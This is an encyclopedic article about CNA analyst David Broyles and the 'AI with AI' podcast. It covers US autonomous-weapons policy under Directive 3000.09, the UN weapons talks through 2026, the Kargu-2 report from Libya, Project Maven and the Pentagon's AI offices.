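# David Broyles and CNA's "AI with AI" podcast on military artificial intelligence

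## David Broyles, CNA and how the podcast worked

David Broyles is an analyst at CNA, a US nonprofit research organisation that works for the Navy and other parts of government. He and his colleague Andrew ("Andy") Ilachinski presented "AI with AI", a podcast on artificial intelligence research and its military uses, from the autumn of 2017 to 24 February 2023. The second "AI" in the title is Ilachinski's initials. The hosts followed the international talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action), the Pentagon's efforts to adopt machine learning, and research ranging from game-playing programs to ChatGPT.

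### CNA and its field analysts

CNA has nearly 700 staff and two main parts, according to CNA (2024). The Institute for Public Research works for federal, state and local agencies. The Center for Naval Analyses is the Navy Department's federally funded research and development centre, and does long-term research that the department's own staff or ordinary contractors could not do as well. The federal purchasing rule on such centres, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, gives them access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, that a normal contractor would not see. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, the government expects the long relationship to help a centre recruit and keep specialists, and learn its sponsor's needs well enough to respond quickly.

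CNA grew out of work in the Second World War, when researchers deployed with the Navy to study the German submarine threat at first hand, according to *Physics and physicists at the Center for Naval Analyses*, in Physics Today. CNA's *Field Program* still posts analysts for two to three years to commands such as aircraft carrier strike groups and Marine expeditionary forces, and sends more in a crisis. They help commanders run operations, and they collect data for later studies, since much of it disappears once an operation ends. Admiral Stanley Arthur, who commanded US naval forces in the 1991 Gulf War, credited them with gathering data "before it can be lost or diluted", in a tribute that CNA reprints. He added that they delighted in telling admirals and generals "what they don't want to hear". CNA has an obvious interest in repeating this praise, but the analysts did assemble an 18-volume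 reconstruction of the war after they returned.

CNA set up a Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence because it expected the two technologies to change the character of warfare. CNA's fact sheet *AI, Robots, and Swarms* lists Larry Lewis, later a guest on the podcast, as the center's director. By 2025 it was called the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and much of its work was outside defence. CNA's *Decision-Making Support to Government Leaders in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes projects on AI in aviation for the Federal Aviation Administration and on language models for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, as well as video analysis for the Defense Department.

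### Broyles's career

Broyles came to defence analysis from chemistry, in which he has a bachelor's degree from Washington University in St. Louis and a doctorate from Cornell. An archived version of CNA's *David Broyles, Ph.D* gives the fullest account of his early work, which was practical and mostly naval. He worked on mine warfare, improvised bombs, the Littoral Combat Ship (a small, fast warship) and the Navy's system for reporting its readiness. He represented CNA at the Navy Expeditionary Combat Command and at the Naval Mine and Anti-Submarine Warfare Command, and was CNA's main analyst to Admiral John C. Harvey Jr. at US Fleet Forces Command in Norfolk, Virginia.

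He also analysed electronic warfare for the Navy and the Army in Baghdad during the Iraq war, with a unit that worked on jamming the radio signals that set off roadside bombs. During the war in Afghanistan, he analysed Marine Corps operations at Regional Command Southwest under Brigadier General Daniel D. Yoo. CNA does not give dates for these postings.

In April 2017, a few months before the podcast began, Broyles and Brody Blankenship argued in *The Role of Special Operations Forces in Global Competition* that the United States was preparing for the wrong contest. American planners call the period before a conflict "Phase 0", and they had mostly used it to prepare for a future war by training partner forces and making plans. Meanwhile, rival states were taking ambiguous steps to get what they wanted without a war. Broyles and Blankenship proposed a "counteractive" approach that would respond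 to those steps as they happened, with actions meant to calm a situation, stop the adversary's activity or push matters towards open conflict. Their examples include deception, covert harassment and undermining an adversary's authority. They thought special operations forces were best suited to this work, but that sixteen years of counterterrorism and counterinsurgency had weakened some of the necessary skills.

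The study began as a narrower look at naval special forces facing an enemy able to keep US forces out of a region. The two analysts widened it after finding that this framing made people think of high-tech conventional war. They concede that their scheme has a weakness. The adversary's response determines whether an action calms things down or inflames them, so a planner cannot be sure in advance which kind of action he is choosing. Broyles and Blankenship left it to others to do the regional analysis that might help him.

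The archived biography, which includes a news item from January 2019, lists Broyles as a Research Team Leader. It puts cyber and special operations first among his specialisms and includes "Autonomy, AI and Drones" in a list of expertise. The current version of CNA's *David Broyles, Ph.D* lists him as a Principal Research Scientist and moves AI and autonomy up to second, after cyber operations. It also credits him with directing research on what technology means for human development and warfare, and with a framework for prioritising military uses of AI. CNA's 2025 brochure names him and Erin Mohres as contacts for its AI centre.

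### Ilachinski and "AI, Robots, and Swarms"

Ilachinski was the podcast's specialist. He has a doctorate in physics from Stony Brook and became known at CNA for agent-based models, simulations in which many simple software agents follow their own rules and the analyst observes how the group behaves. CNA's biography, *Andrew Ilachinski*, credits him with two of the earliest such models of land warfare. It also quotes him telling the trade publication Breaking Defense in October 2017 that AI would affect human culture more than anything in history, within his children's lifetime if not his own.

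The first episode was about *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a report Ilachinski had finished that January. He starts from a year of striking results in AI, above all a machine's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol, and asks what they mean for a military whose unmanned aircraft had increased from 163 in 2003 to nearly 11,000 in 2013. He separates automated systems, which handle situations their designers foresaw, from autonomous ones, which must work out and choose their own courses of action when something unforeseen happens. Autonomous systems have to learn, so they will sometimes surprise their makers. Ilachinski calls AI fundamentally unpredictable and says that people can have either high performance or an understanding of how the machine achieves it. He bases this trade-off on a handful of recent breakthroughs, so it is better read as a warning than as an established law.

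From there he identifies four gaps between the technology and the Pentagon's ways of working:

- **Speed.** A weapons programme took 91 months on average from the first formal comparison of options to a usable system, and an information technology programme took 81. In roughly that time commercial researchers had gone from early experiments with deep learning on graphics chips to beating the Go champion.
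- **Testing.** Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers were used to closed, scripted trials. They cannot search every state that an autonomous system might enter, and a machine that goes on learning after it passes needs testing again.
- **Concepts.** Engineers, programme managers and commanders had no agreed definition of autonomy. Scales running from 0 (full human control) to 10 (full autonomy) were little help, because they ignore the mission and the setting.
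- **Operations.** Planners fitted unmanned systems into concepts written for crewed ones, and so carried over human limits that the machines did not have.

Ilachinski ends by recommending ten studies, including wargames to develop new ways of operating, new testing standards, and an analysis of how an international ban on autonomous weapons would constrain US forces. His first recommendation is that operational analysts act as go-betweens for commercial researchers and the military. The podcast, in which two defence analysts explain new machine-learning papers, fits that description well, though that may not be why it was started.

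Broyles approved the report for CNA, signing for Special Activities and Innovation in the Operations Evaluation Group, the division that helps run the field postings. His signature connects him with Ilachinski's AI work about nine months before the podcast, though approving a colleague's study for release doesn't mean he agreed with all of it.

### Format

In the first episode, *Welcome to AI with AI*, Ilachinski went through the report and recommended some books and films. The hosts soon settled into a pattern of starting with news from governments, armed forces and companies, moving on to research papers, and often finishing with a book or video of the week. In CNA's episode list, the episode of 2 December 2022 is typical of the later years. It opened with a copyright lawsuit over AI-written code, then covered the last flight of an experimental self-flying Black Hawk helicopter and Cicero,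 a Meta AI agent that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. The hosts then discussed a free data science textbook and a talk by the sociologist Andrew Pickering on the history of cybernetics.

That episode was titled "Battledrone Galactica". Others were "NOMARS Attacks!" and "The AI Who Loved Me". Broyles tried to explain the odd titles to listeners at the start of the second season, on 26 October 2018 (AI with AI, 2018).

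Many guests were Broyles's colleagues at CNA. Larry Lewis described that month's UN meeting on autonomous weapons on 24 November 2017, in one of the earliest episodes of AI with AI (2017). Sam Bendett of CNA's Russia Studies Program returned several times during the war in Ukraine. Other guests came from the services, military education and outside defence. In April 2018 Broyles and Anna Williams, another CNA analyst, interviewed Captain Sharif Calfee about unmanned systems in two parts. AI with AI (2018) released both on the same day. Kristen Fletcher and Marina Lesse of the Naval Postgraduate School discussed maritime law in February 2023. The presenters of AI Today, a podcast about AI in business, interviewed Broyles and Ilachinski on their own show and later appeared in CNA's *AI Today, Tomorrow, & Forever*.

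CNA promised a new episode every Friday on its page for *AI with AI*. Episodes were recorded a week ahead, so listeners to the 22 December 2017 episode heard the hosts speculate about a NASA announcement that was taking place during the recording (AI with AI, 2017). CNA also attached a disclaimer that the views were those of the commentators and did not necessarily reflect those of CNA or its sponsors. This separation is useful to CNA, which depends on government sponsors and handles their sensitive data, and it means that nothing said on the show counts as a CNA finding.

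### Dates and number of episodes

CNA's publications conflict on when the podcast started. The 2025 brochure gives 2019, which cannot be right. AI with AI (2017) released its fourth episode on 10 November 2017, so the first probably came out around 20 October, if the show was already weekly, as it was that November. CNA's *What is AI?* (2019), a set of slides for a panel discussion, reports that the show had reached 62 episodes by 18 January 2019 and was well into its second season.

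CNA billed the final episode, *All Good Things*, as the last "for now". In it, the hosts looked back to the Go story they had begun with "6 years ago". The podcast had run for about five years and four months, but it was in its sixth season, which may explain the figure.

Episodes came out weekly in late 2017, but by December 2021 AI with AI (2021) was releasing one every two weeks. It mostly kept to that schedule until it ended, with a few gaps and occasional repeats.

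Podcast directories are a poor guide to the total number of episodes. MyPodcastData's *AI with AI* lists exactly 100, at about one every ten days, which would reach back from February 2023 only to the middle of 2020. But the hosts celebrated their hundredth episode in season two, with a new theme song and messages from listeners, in CNA's *In the Year 20XX*. Season four had 39 numbered episodes by the end of 2021, six new episodes followed between July and September 2022, and season six had eight. Added to the first hundred, these make 153, not counting season three, the rest of season two or the first half of 2022.

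### What the record shows of Broyles's opinions

Most of the written record consists of short episode summaries, which are good evidence of what the hosts discussed, when and with whom, but weak evidence of what Broyles thought. Nearly all of them take the form "Andy and Dave discuss", followed by a list of topics, so when a summary includes a judgement, it is usually unclear whose it was. A July 2022 summary, for instance, follows a Chinese team's claim to have run an AI model as sophisticated as a human brain with "not quite, though", which could be the view of Broyles, Ilachinski or whoever wrote the summary. CNA's *Pushback on AI, Meta-learning, and Robot Expressions*, from the first season, covers employees and researchers who objected to certain uses of AI. It describes Broyles's arms as "flailing wildly" by the end of the episode but does not record whether he sided with the objectors.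 The topics are some guide to his interests, though he chose them with Ilachinski. The special operations report sets out an argument under his name, but he wrote it with Blankenship, it concerns a different subject, and CNA issued it as the organisation's own "best opinion".

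## Autonomous weapons and human control

Episode summaries attribute few opinions to Broyles alone, but one concerns vocabulary. On 3 June 2022 the hosts discussed a new Chinese ship designed to carry drones, and CNA's *Top Gan* notes that "Dave wonders about the use of the terms unmanned and autonomous". The summary doesn't give his reasons, but the ship shows how the terms can cause confusion. China launched the Zhu Hai Yun that May, ostensibly for marine research and reportedly with an AI operating system capable of at least semi-autonomous operation, according to TWZ's *China Launches Drone Ship That Acts As A Mothership For More Drones* (2022). "Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard, while "autonomous" describes how much the machine decides for itself. Even a ship that navigates itself may play no part in choosing what its drones attack.

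Broyles returned to the point that August in an interview with BMNT, a defence innovation company. He and the interviewer, A'ndre Gonawela, discussed what CNA's *The Race for Autonomy* (2022) calls the "lingering confusion" between unmanned and autonomous systems, and how to help Pentagon leaders better understand what autonomous systems do.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and could stop it. A remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper is not autonomous, because a crew on the ground flies it and decides on each shot. The directive classifies a homing missile as semi-autonomous if a pilot picks the target and fires the missile at it.

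The line between autonomous and automated is harder to draw. Ilachinski called a machine autonomous if it could cope with the unforeseen, but the directive's definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. Some warships carry a defensive gun that detects an incoming missile and fires by itself. Because the gun follows fairly simple rules, it is automated by Ilachinski's definition but autonomous by the directive's. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts weapons like this gun if people supervise them and they defend ships or bases against sudden attack.

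The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Many campaigners and diplomats prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". It sounds stricter, since a commander can use judgment in launching a weapon and then have no control over it, but governments have never agreed on what the phrase means.

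Shawn Steene, who managed the policy as an official and belonged to the US delegation at the UN weapons talks, explained the directive on the podcast on 20 July 2018. He and the host, Larry Lewis, discussed misconceptions about military AI and how these surfaced in Geneva. CNA's *Terminator or Data?* jokes that delegates should have to watch Star Trek before the next meeting. AI with AI (2018) released the Steene episode while Broyles and Ilachinski were taking a week off, so it is not evidence of Broyles's views.

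### The UN talks on the podcast, 2017 to 2021

The UN weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They began holding informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a formal group of experts first met in November 2017. In CNA's *Slaughterbots and Fruit Flies*, the hosts described that meeting as laying the groundwork. Lewis came on the following week to describe the group's purpose, the mood of the camps and the possible next steps. The experts had only a "mandate to discuss" the subject, according to CNA's *U.N. Convention on Conventional Weapons, Part I*, so they could not negotiate a treaty.

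More than 70 countries took part in the late summer 2018 meeting, the sixth since 2014, according to CNA's *Enter the Dragonfly*. The hosts highlighted the British delegation's role and position. British doctrine at the time used "autonomous" only for machines that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. A British promise not to build autonomous weapons therefore ruled out much less than the same promise would have under the American definition.

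On 5 October 2018 Lewis took the hosts through the draft document from that meeting, "Emerging Commonalities, Conclusions, and Recommendations". It covered possible guiding principles, how to characterise the weapons, the human role in using them, related technologies and states' options. Its main recommendation was ten days of further discussion in 2019 (AI with AI 2018). Lewis returned with Anna Williams in the spring of 2019, in CNA's *LAWS & DOTAr*, to report on the next meeting.

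According to CNA's *The WHO AI*, the agenda had "moved on to promoting a common understanding and definition" by the first session of 2021, but the 2018 draft already had a section on the same problem. That May the hosts had discussed the difficulty of agreeing on definitions with Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, in an episode of AI with AI (2021). Part of the difficulty is technical, but a definition also determines who has to give something up, so any state that owns a borderline weapon has a reason to want a definition that excludes it.

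### Human control before the moment of firing

Lewis and Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral candidate at VU University Amsterdam and a visiting scholar at Harvard Law School, joined the hosts for a two-part discussion in early 2018. They took a broader view of human control than the common picture of someone approving each shot. According to the summary of CNA's *Lethal Autonomy and the Military Targeting Process, Part I*, autonomy is not simply an issue "at the boom".

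American doctrine divides targeting into six stages. In a planned air strike, for example, a commander first sets the objectives. Staff officers then find and check possible targets, and work out which weapons would suit them and what damage to expect. The commander approves a target and assigns a unit, the unit plans and carries out the attack, and analysts assess the result. By the time a pilot releases a satellite-guided bomb at a set of coordinates, other people have made most of the important decisions, and the pilot may not be able to see the target. Any human control over the strike therefore comes mainly from the earlier stages.

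Software can be used at those stages too. A program that recommends targets to a staff officer is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person still chooses them, but a tired officer who accepts every recommendation exercises little control. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive under President Biden, has a similar worry. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider sums up their conversation by saying that the serious risks are "less about killer drones and more about generals over-trusting their dashboards".

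Lewis developed the argument in a CNA report, *Redefining Human Control*. He drew on lessons from recent American operations to argue for what CNA calls "a wider framework" for human control over the use of force. The 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, supports his argument. People controlled the gunship throughout, but the crew had taken off without the list of protected sites and mistook the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized. Having the list would probably have helped more than having another person controlling the weapons.

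A weakness of the argument is that when control is spread over many people and several days, it can be hard to establish who had it. A government could call a weapon controlled because its mission plan had been approved, even though nobody knew what the weapon would encounter on arrival. Circumstances also change after approval. If a family walks into the target area, a pilot who is watching can call off the attack, but an autonomous weapon can do so only if its designers prepared it to recognise the change.

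If the earlier controls add to the final decision, a treaty could still require a person to make the last choice. If they can replace it, weapons that choose their own targets are acceptable as long as people limit where, when and against what they operate. The American emphasis on "appropriate" judgment allows the second interpretation.

### The case for a ban and the replies

Human Rights Watch has campaigned against fully autonomous weapons since 2012. The laws of war require an attacker to tell civilians from fighters and to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain. Human Rights Watch argues that both require judging people's intentions and circumstances, which software can't do reliably. It also objects to letting a machine that doesn't understand the value of a life decide to kill someone. And it fears that nobody would answer for a wrongful death, since the commander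 may not have foreseen it and the programmer did not intend it. According to AI with AI, the hosts in September 2020 covered the organisation's survey of governments' positions. Broyles discussed the ethical and accountability objections with Lewis in CNA's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*.

In May 2021, the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, as well as those designed to attack people. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets, area and duration. These rules could allow a ship's anti-missile gun but would prohibit a drone that hunts soldiers. The hosts of CNA's podcast reported the call for new rules on 4 June 2021, in *Just the Tip of the Skyborg*.

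Opponents of a ban reply that existing law already binds anyone who uses any weapon. They add that machines do not panic or take revenge, and might in time make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A ban would also have a military drawback. CNA has found that autonomous weapons could bring important, "potentially even critical", capabilities to US forces, and it suggests exploring them first in lower-risk settings. Nothing ties Broyles personally to CNA's position. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law assumes a person is making the decision, and that a flaw in a program will appear in every copy of the weapon.

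Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to enforce because the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be a software update, which an inspector could easily miss. In March 2021, the hosts of AI with AI chose a study of ways to verify arms control agreements on AI as their report of the week.

Campaigners also worry about who else would get the weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, dramatised this concern in *Slaughterbots*, a short film from November 2017 that gave the podcast an episode title. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge, and unknown attackers use them against politicians and students. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, replied in IEEE Spectrum that armies could develop defences against small drones and that a treaty would not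 stop terrorists from building them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and others behind the film answered that terrorists would struggle to make such drones in large numbers but could get them if arms companies mass-produced them, which a treaty could prevent. Their argument is a good one about factory production, but it does little to address small groups that convert commercial drones.

The institute released a second film, *if human: kill()*, before the third UN session of 2021. The hosts covered the film that December in the episode *Is it Alive or is it Xeno-rex?*.

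### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In a report published between the two films, the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya described what may have been an attack on people by such a weapon. In March 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and flies into its target. According to the panel, its users had programmed it to attack without a data connection to the operator.

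Many news reports treated this as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The podcast was more careful in its summary of the 11 June 2021 episode, *Someday My ‘Nets Will Code*, which puts "fully autonomous" in quotation marks and notes that it was unclear whether anyone had died and that many other important details were missing.

The absence of a data connection does not establish whether the Kargu-2 chose its own targets. If a soldier picks out a truck on a screen and orders an attack, and the drone then loses contact and flies on into the truck, it is a semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, much like a homing missile. If the soldier instead sends the drone to a stretch of road with instructions to attack any military vehicle it recognises, it is an autonomous weapon. The panel's description is consistent with both cases, and it does not establish whether the Kargu-2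 or an ordinary drone carried out any particular attack. The manufacturer's chief executive, who had a commercial interest in defending the Kargu-2, later said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

Lewis and Ekelhof's approach also raises the questions of who approved the stretch of road, how long the drone could search it, and whether civilians were using it too. An attack on a road carrying only military convoys would be much easier to justify than the same attack on a road full of refugees, whichever mode the drone was in.

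Later cases have similar gaps. On 16 July 2021, AI with AI covered a report that Israel had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza to locate, identify and attack Hamas militants. Another claim, which its author defends in CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, is that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat in the war in Ukraine. The hedge is understandable because an outsider who examines the wreckage can identify the drone but will usually struggle to show who or what picked the target.

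### American rules without a treaty

While the UN talks were still focused on definitions, current and former American officials wrote their own rules. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, released seven *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* in the spring of 2021. Work's title refers to using weapons in battle, whereas Directive 3000.09 is mostly about designing, testing and approving them. The word "functionalities" also avoids having to decide whether a whole weapon is autonomous. According to *Mnemosyne That Before*, CNA's summary of the 7 May 2021 episode, the principles "provide a useful way to discuss issues surrounding autonomous weapons". The summary does not attribute this judgment to either host.

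In the same June 2022 episode in which Broyles questioned the terms for the Chinese ship, the hosts reported that the Pentagon would update the directive, with its new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in charge. The update, published in January 2023, kept the definition, the standard of "appropriate" human judgment and the approval by senior officials. It added a requirement to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The Defense Department said on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing that the update brought the 2012 standards into line with advances in AI. Broyles and Ilachinski discussed it with their maritime law guests, Fletcher and Lesse, on 10 February 2023 in the episode *Up, Up, and Autonomy!*, which also covered that month's high-altitude balloon incident.

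Two weeks later, in the final episode, the hosts covered a State Department political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and test flights of an AI-piloted F-16 variant, according to CNA. The declaration asks states to adopt good practices but does not legally bind them. It lets the United States promote its own standards abroad without a treaty.

### The 2026 review conference

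The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference that could have started treaty negotiations. In October a coalition of 50 states had asked for a strict negotiating mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, a group led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the opening day, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that Russia and the United States were prepared to oppose binding rules.

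The week turned into an argument over wording, which *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces. A clear majority had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Supporters of a treaty made concessions through Friday night, and at about two in the morning they were proposing only to negotiate an instrument whose legal force was undecided. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

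Løvold supports a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. He blames both Russia and the United States. He says the United States had helped to weaken the text earlier, but his account is more damning of Russia, which held out to the end. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations.

The compromise gives countries two years to suggest binding or optional rules, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). All 128 parties must still agree to any result. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, but the convention has not produced one in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The states had a mandate to elaborate, whereas the mandate Lewis described nine years earlier was to discuss. Løvold concludes that supporters of legal rules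 will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A separate treaty could go ahead without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless it joined.

The United States prefers that each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, and the Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. That makes Directive 3000.09 the main American rule on the subject. The directive went more than ten years before its 2023 update. In September 2025, INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposed that the Pentagon review and revise it every two to three years, because the technology has advanced beyond the assessment on which the directive is based.

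## Military adoption of AI and competition with China and Russia

In October 2017, as the podcast was starting, Ilachinski published *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a condensed version of his report on robots and swarms, and Broyles again approved it for release. Ilachinski (2017) attributes much of the Pentagon's trouble with AI to a change in who pays for new technology. During the Cold War, the United States twice used technology to make up for Soviet military advantages, first with long-range missiles and air defence networks, then with stealth aircraft, GPS and precision weapons. The Defense Department paid for most of that research. In November 2014 it announced a "Third Offset" based on AI and autonomous systems, but this time commercial companies were doing nearly all the important work.

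### The four gaps and the risk of spreading money thinly

The condensed version keeps the January report's four gaps (speed, testing, concepts and operations) and explains why slow purchasing is hard to fix. Congress had ordered a new process for buying information technology. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had studied purchasing several times, but none of those studies explicitly mentioned autonomy. Most of the progress came from special offices that worked around the normal process, which hardly changed.

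His comparison of military and commercial speed is less exact than it looks. He compares the 91 months that an average weapons programme takes, a figure from a 2009 report, with the time taken by the research that led to AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol. A research result is not a finished product, let alone a weapon that has to work after months at sea. The comparison is fairer for software, since a company may replace a program several times before the Pentagon finishes buying one.

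A lack of data is another obstacle. AlphaGo learned from about 30 million moves by strong human players and then played itself several million times. Armed forces rarely have comparable data. For example, there are no records of a million missile attacks on ships. Ilachinski found that recent government reports on AI had paid little attention to how much and what kind of data military systems would need.

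More money would not solve these problems if the services spent it badly. According to CNA's *A Strategic Framework for Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the strategists behind the Third Offset thought its greatest risk was that the services would adopt AI enthusiastically but haphazardly, in a "peanut butter spread". CNA's AI centre therefore proposed that the Navy ask two questions about each possible use:

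- **"Can I?"** Is today's AI capable of the task, and does the Navy have enough unbiased data for it?
- **"Should I?"** Does the project serve the most urgent plans in the National Defense Strategy, fill a gap in what forces can do, answer a rival's progress, or save money?

The centre's model is the Pentagon of the 1970s and 1980s, which concentrated on a few applications, such as guided weapons and networks for sharing target information, that proved decisive in the 1991 Gulf War. The centre also recommends starting with short pilot projects, because some will fail. The second question would exclude few projects, though, if a project needs only one good reason to pass. Almost any proposal might save money, and an official who believes an exaggerated report about China could use it to justify nearly any project.

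A well-chosen AI project still needs people who know how to use it. CNA gives the example of the tank. The British invented it, but the Germans used it better early in the Second World War because they had developed the training, doctrine and organisation for it. The equivalent work for AI includes collecting and sharing data, writing new tests, and teaching operators how far to trust a system.

### Broyles's framework and the AI Today interview

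CNA's biography credits Broyles with a framework for prioritising AI applications within the military services, but doesn't explain how it works. The framework may correspond to work described in *Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2025), a CNA brochure that lists him as a contact. CNA's scientists made two frameworks for the US Space Force, a "little-picture" one for setting priorities within a mission and a "big-picture" one for the whole service. They also advised on how the frameworks could inform a Space Force AI strategy.

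The answers could differ between the two levels. For example, a unit that tracks satellites might most want a program that flags unusual manoeuvres, while the service as a whole might gain more from storing its data in a common format. CNA doesn't publish the criteria for either framework or name the people who devised them. Broyles may have devised the Space Force frameworks, since the subject closely fits his biography, but this cannot be established. The Navy's two questions are less likely to be his, since CNA lists Lewis and Ilachinski as the contacts for that work.

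In September 2021 Broyles and Ilachinski spent an hour on AI Today, a business podcast presented by Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer. They discussed trends in AI, surprises from four years of presenting their own show, and obstacles to adoption, "especially in military applications", according to CNA's *AI Today*, which doesn't quote either man. According to CNA's 2025 brochure, the hosts of "AI with AI" frequently gave "notes of caution" about the difficulties of using machine learning, but the brochure doesn't separate Broyles's cautions from Ilachinski's.

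### Project Maven and the protest at Google

Ilachinski mentions a new Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team among the military uses of AI in his October 2017 paper. This was the official name of Project Maven, which the Pentagon had begun that April. Its first job was to find objects such as vehicles in drone video, because the military was recording far more than analysts could watch. Maven was one way to adopt AI faster, since a small team could adapt commercial software without waiting for a normal weapons programme.

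The plan depended on companies such as Google being willing to help. The podcast discussed a report that some Google employees were unhappy about the work, in an episode where Larry Lewis sat in for Broyles, according to CNA's *Common Sense, Black Boxes, and Getting Robots to Teach Themselves*. Thousands of employees then signed a petition, and in June 2018 Google announced that it was pulling out. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* describes a Defense Department "reeling" from the loss and struggling to win over the industry.

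Google had defended Maven that April as a way to save lives and spare people tedious work. Less than two months later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would not renew the contract and would avoid AI for weapons. *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet* (2018), a commentary from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, mocks both statements as grand and plays down the contract as small. But a program that picks out vehicles can influence which ones the military attacks, so the employees had reason to think their work contributed to strikes, even though Maven itself did not fire anything.

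Later in 2018 Broyles and Ilachinski covered another protest at Google, over a censored search engine for China. In the same episode they reported that the Pentagon's AI programmes were getting more money, according to CNA. Pentagon leaders complained that Google seemed more willing to do business in China than to work with the American military. Their complaint was about Google's management, since its employees had protested against both the search engine and the military work.

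In December 2020 the hosts discussed a survey of American AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It found that most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. The Google protest had deprived the Pentagon of an important supplier, but it did not reflect opinion across the profession.

### From the JAIC to the Chief Digital and AI Office

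The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread AI beyond Maven. Its early projects included mapping wildfires and predicting when helicopters would need repairs. On 17 July 2020, AI with AI reported that the acting director was shifting the centre towards "joint warfighting operations", meaning combat work involving more than one service.

That episode also covered an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general of whether the department had common rules for AI and was protecting AI data from hackers and insiders. As of March 2020 the JAIC had taken "some steps" towards a governance system, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). CNA's summary of the episode is more critical, citing "a variety of gaps and weaknesses" across the department. The JAIC was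 therefore moving into more dangerous work before the basic rules were finished.

The JAIC also lacked the means to do much on its own. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, wanted more staff, cloud computing and the authority to make purchases, according to Breaking Defense. Congress gave the centre acquisition authority, and a stream of money to use it, in the defence act that the hosts discussed on 18 December 2020. By late February 2021 the JAIC had announced an initiative called Tradewind to speed up AI purchases, along with standing agreements for testing services. In April the hosts reported that it was seeking help with preparing data. These efforts addressed some of the problems that Ilachinski had described in 2017.

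The Pentagon's cloud took much longer to arrive. Shanahan had been waiting for JEDI, a huge contract that was repeatedly delayed and that the Pentagon eventually abandoned. In December 2021, AI with AI reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had been invited to bid for a replacement, and a year later it reported that all four had won contracts. By then the JAIC no longer existed, and Google was again a major Pentagon supplier, four years after announcing its withdrawal from Maven.

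The Pentagon had given the JAIC new duties only months before deciding to close it. In June 2021 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered it to start four activities to promote responsible AI, according to CNA's *No Time to AI*. On 17 December the hosts reported that a new Chief Digital and AI Officer would absorb the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the office of the Chief Data Officer. The merger made sense because an AI office can do little without data and software engineers, but it also meant another reorganisation for staff who had barely begun to use the powers Congress had given them.

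On 6 May 2022 the hosts reported that the job had gone to Craig Martell, a former head of machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, was taking over Maven's AI services for that work. The agency already employed many of the people who would use the software, so this part of Maven was moving from experiment to regular service. Other parts of the project went to Martell's office.

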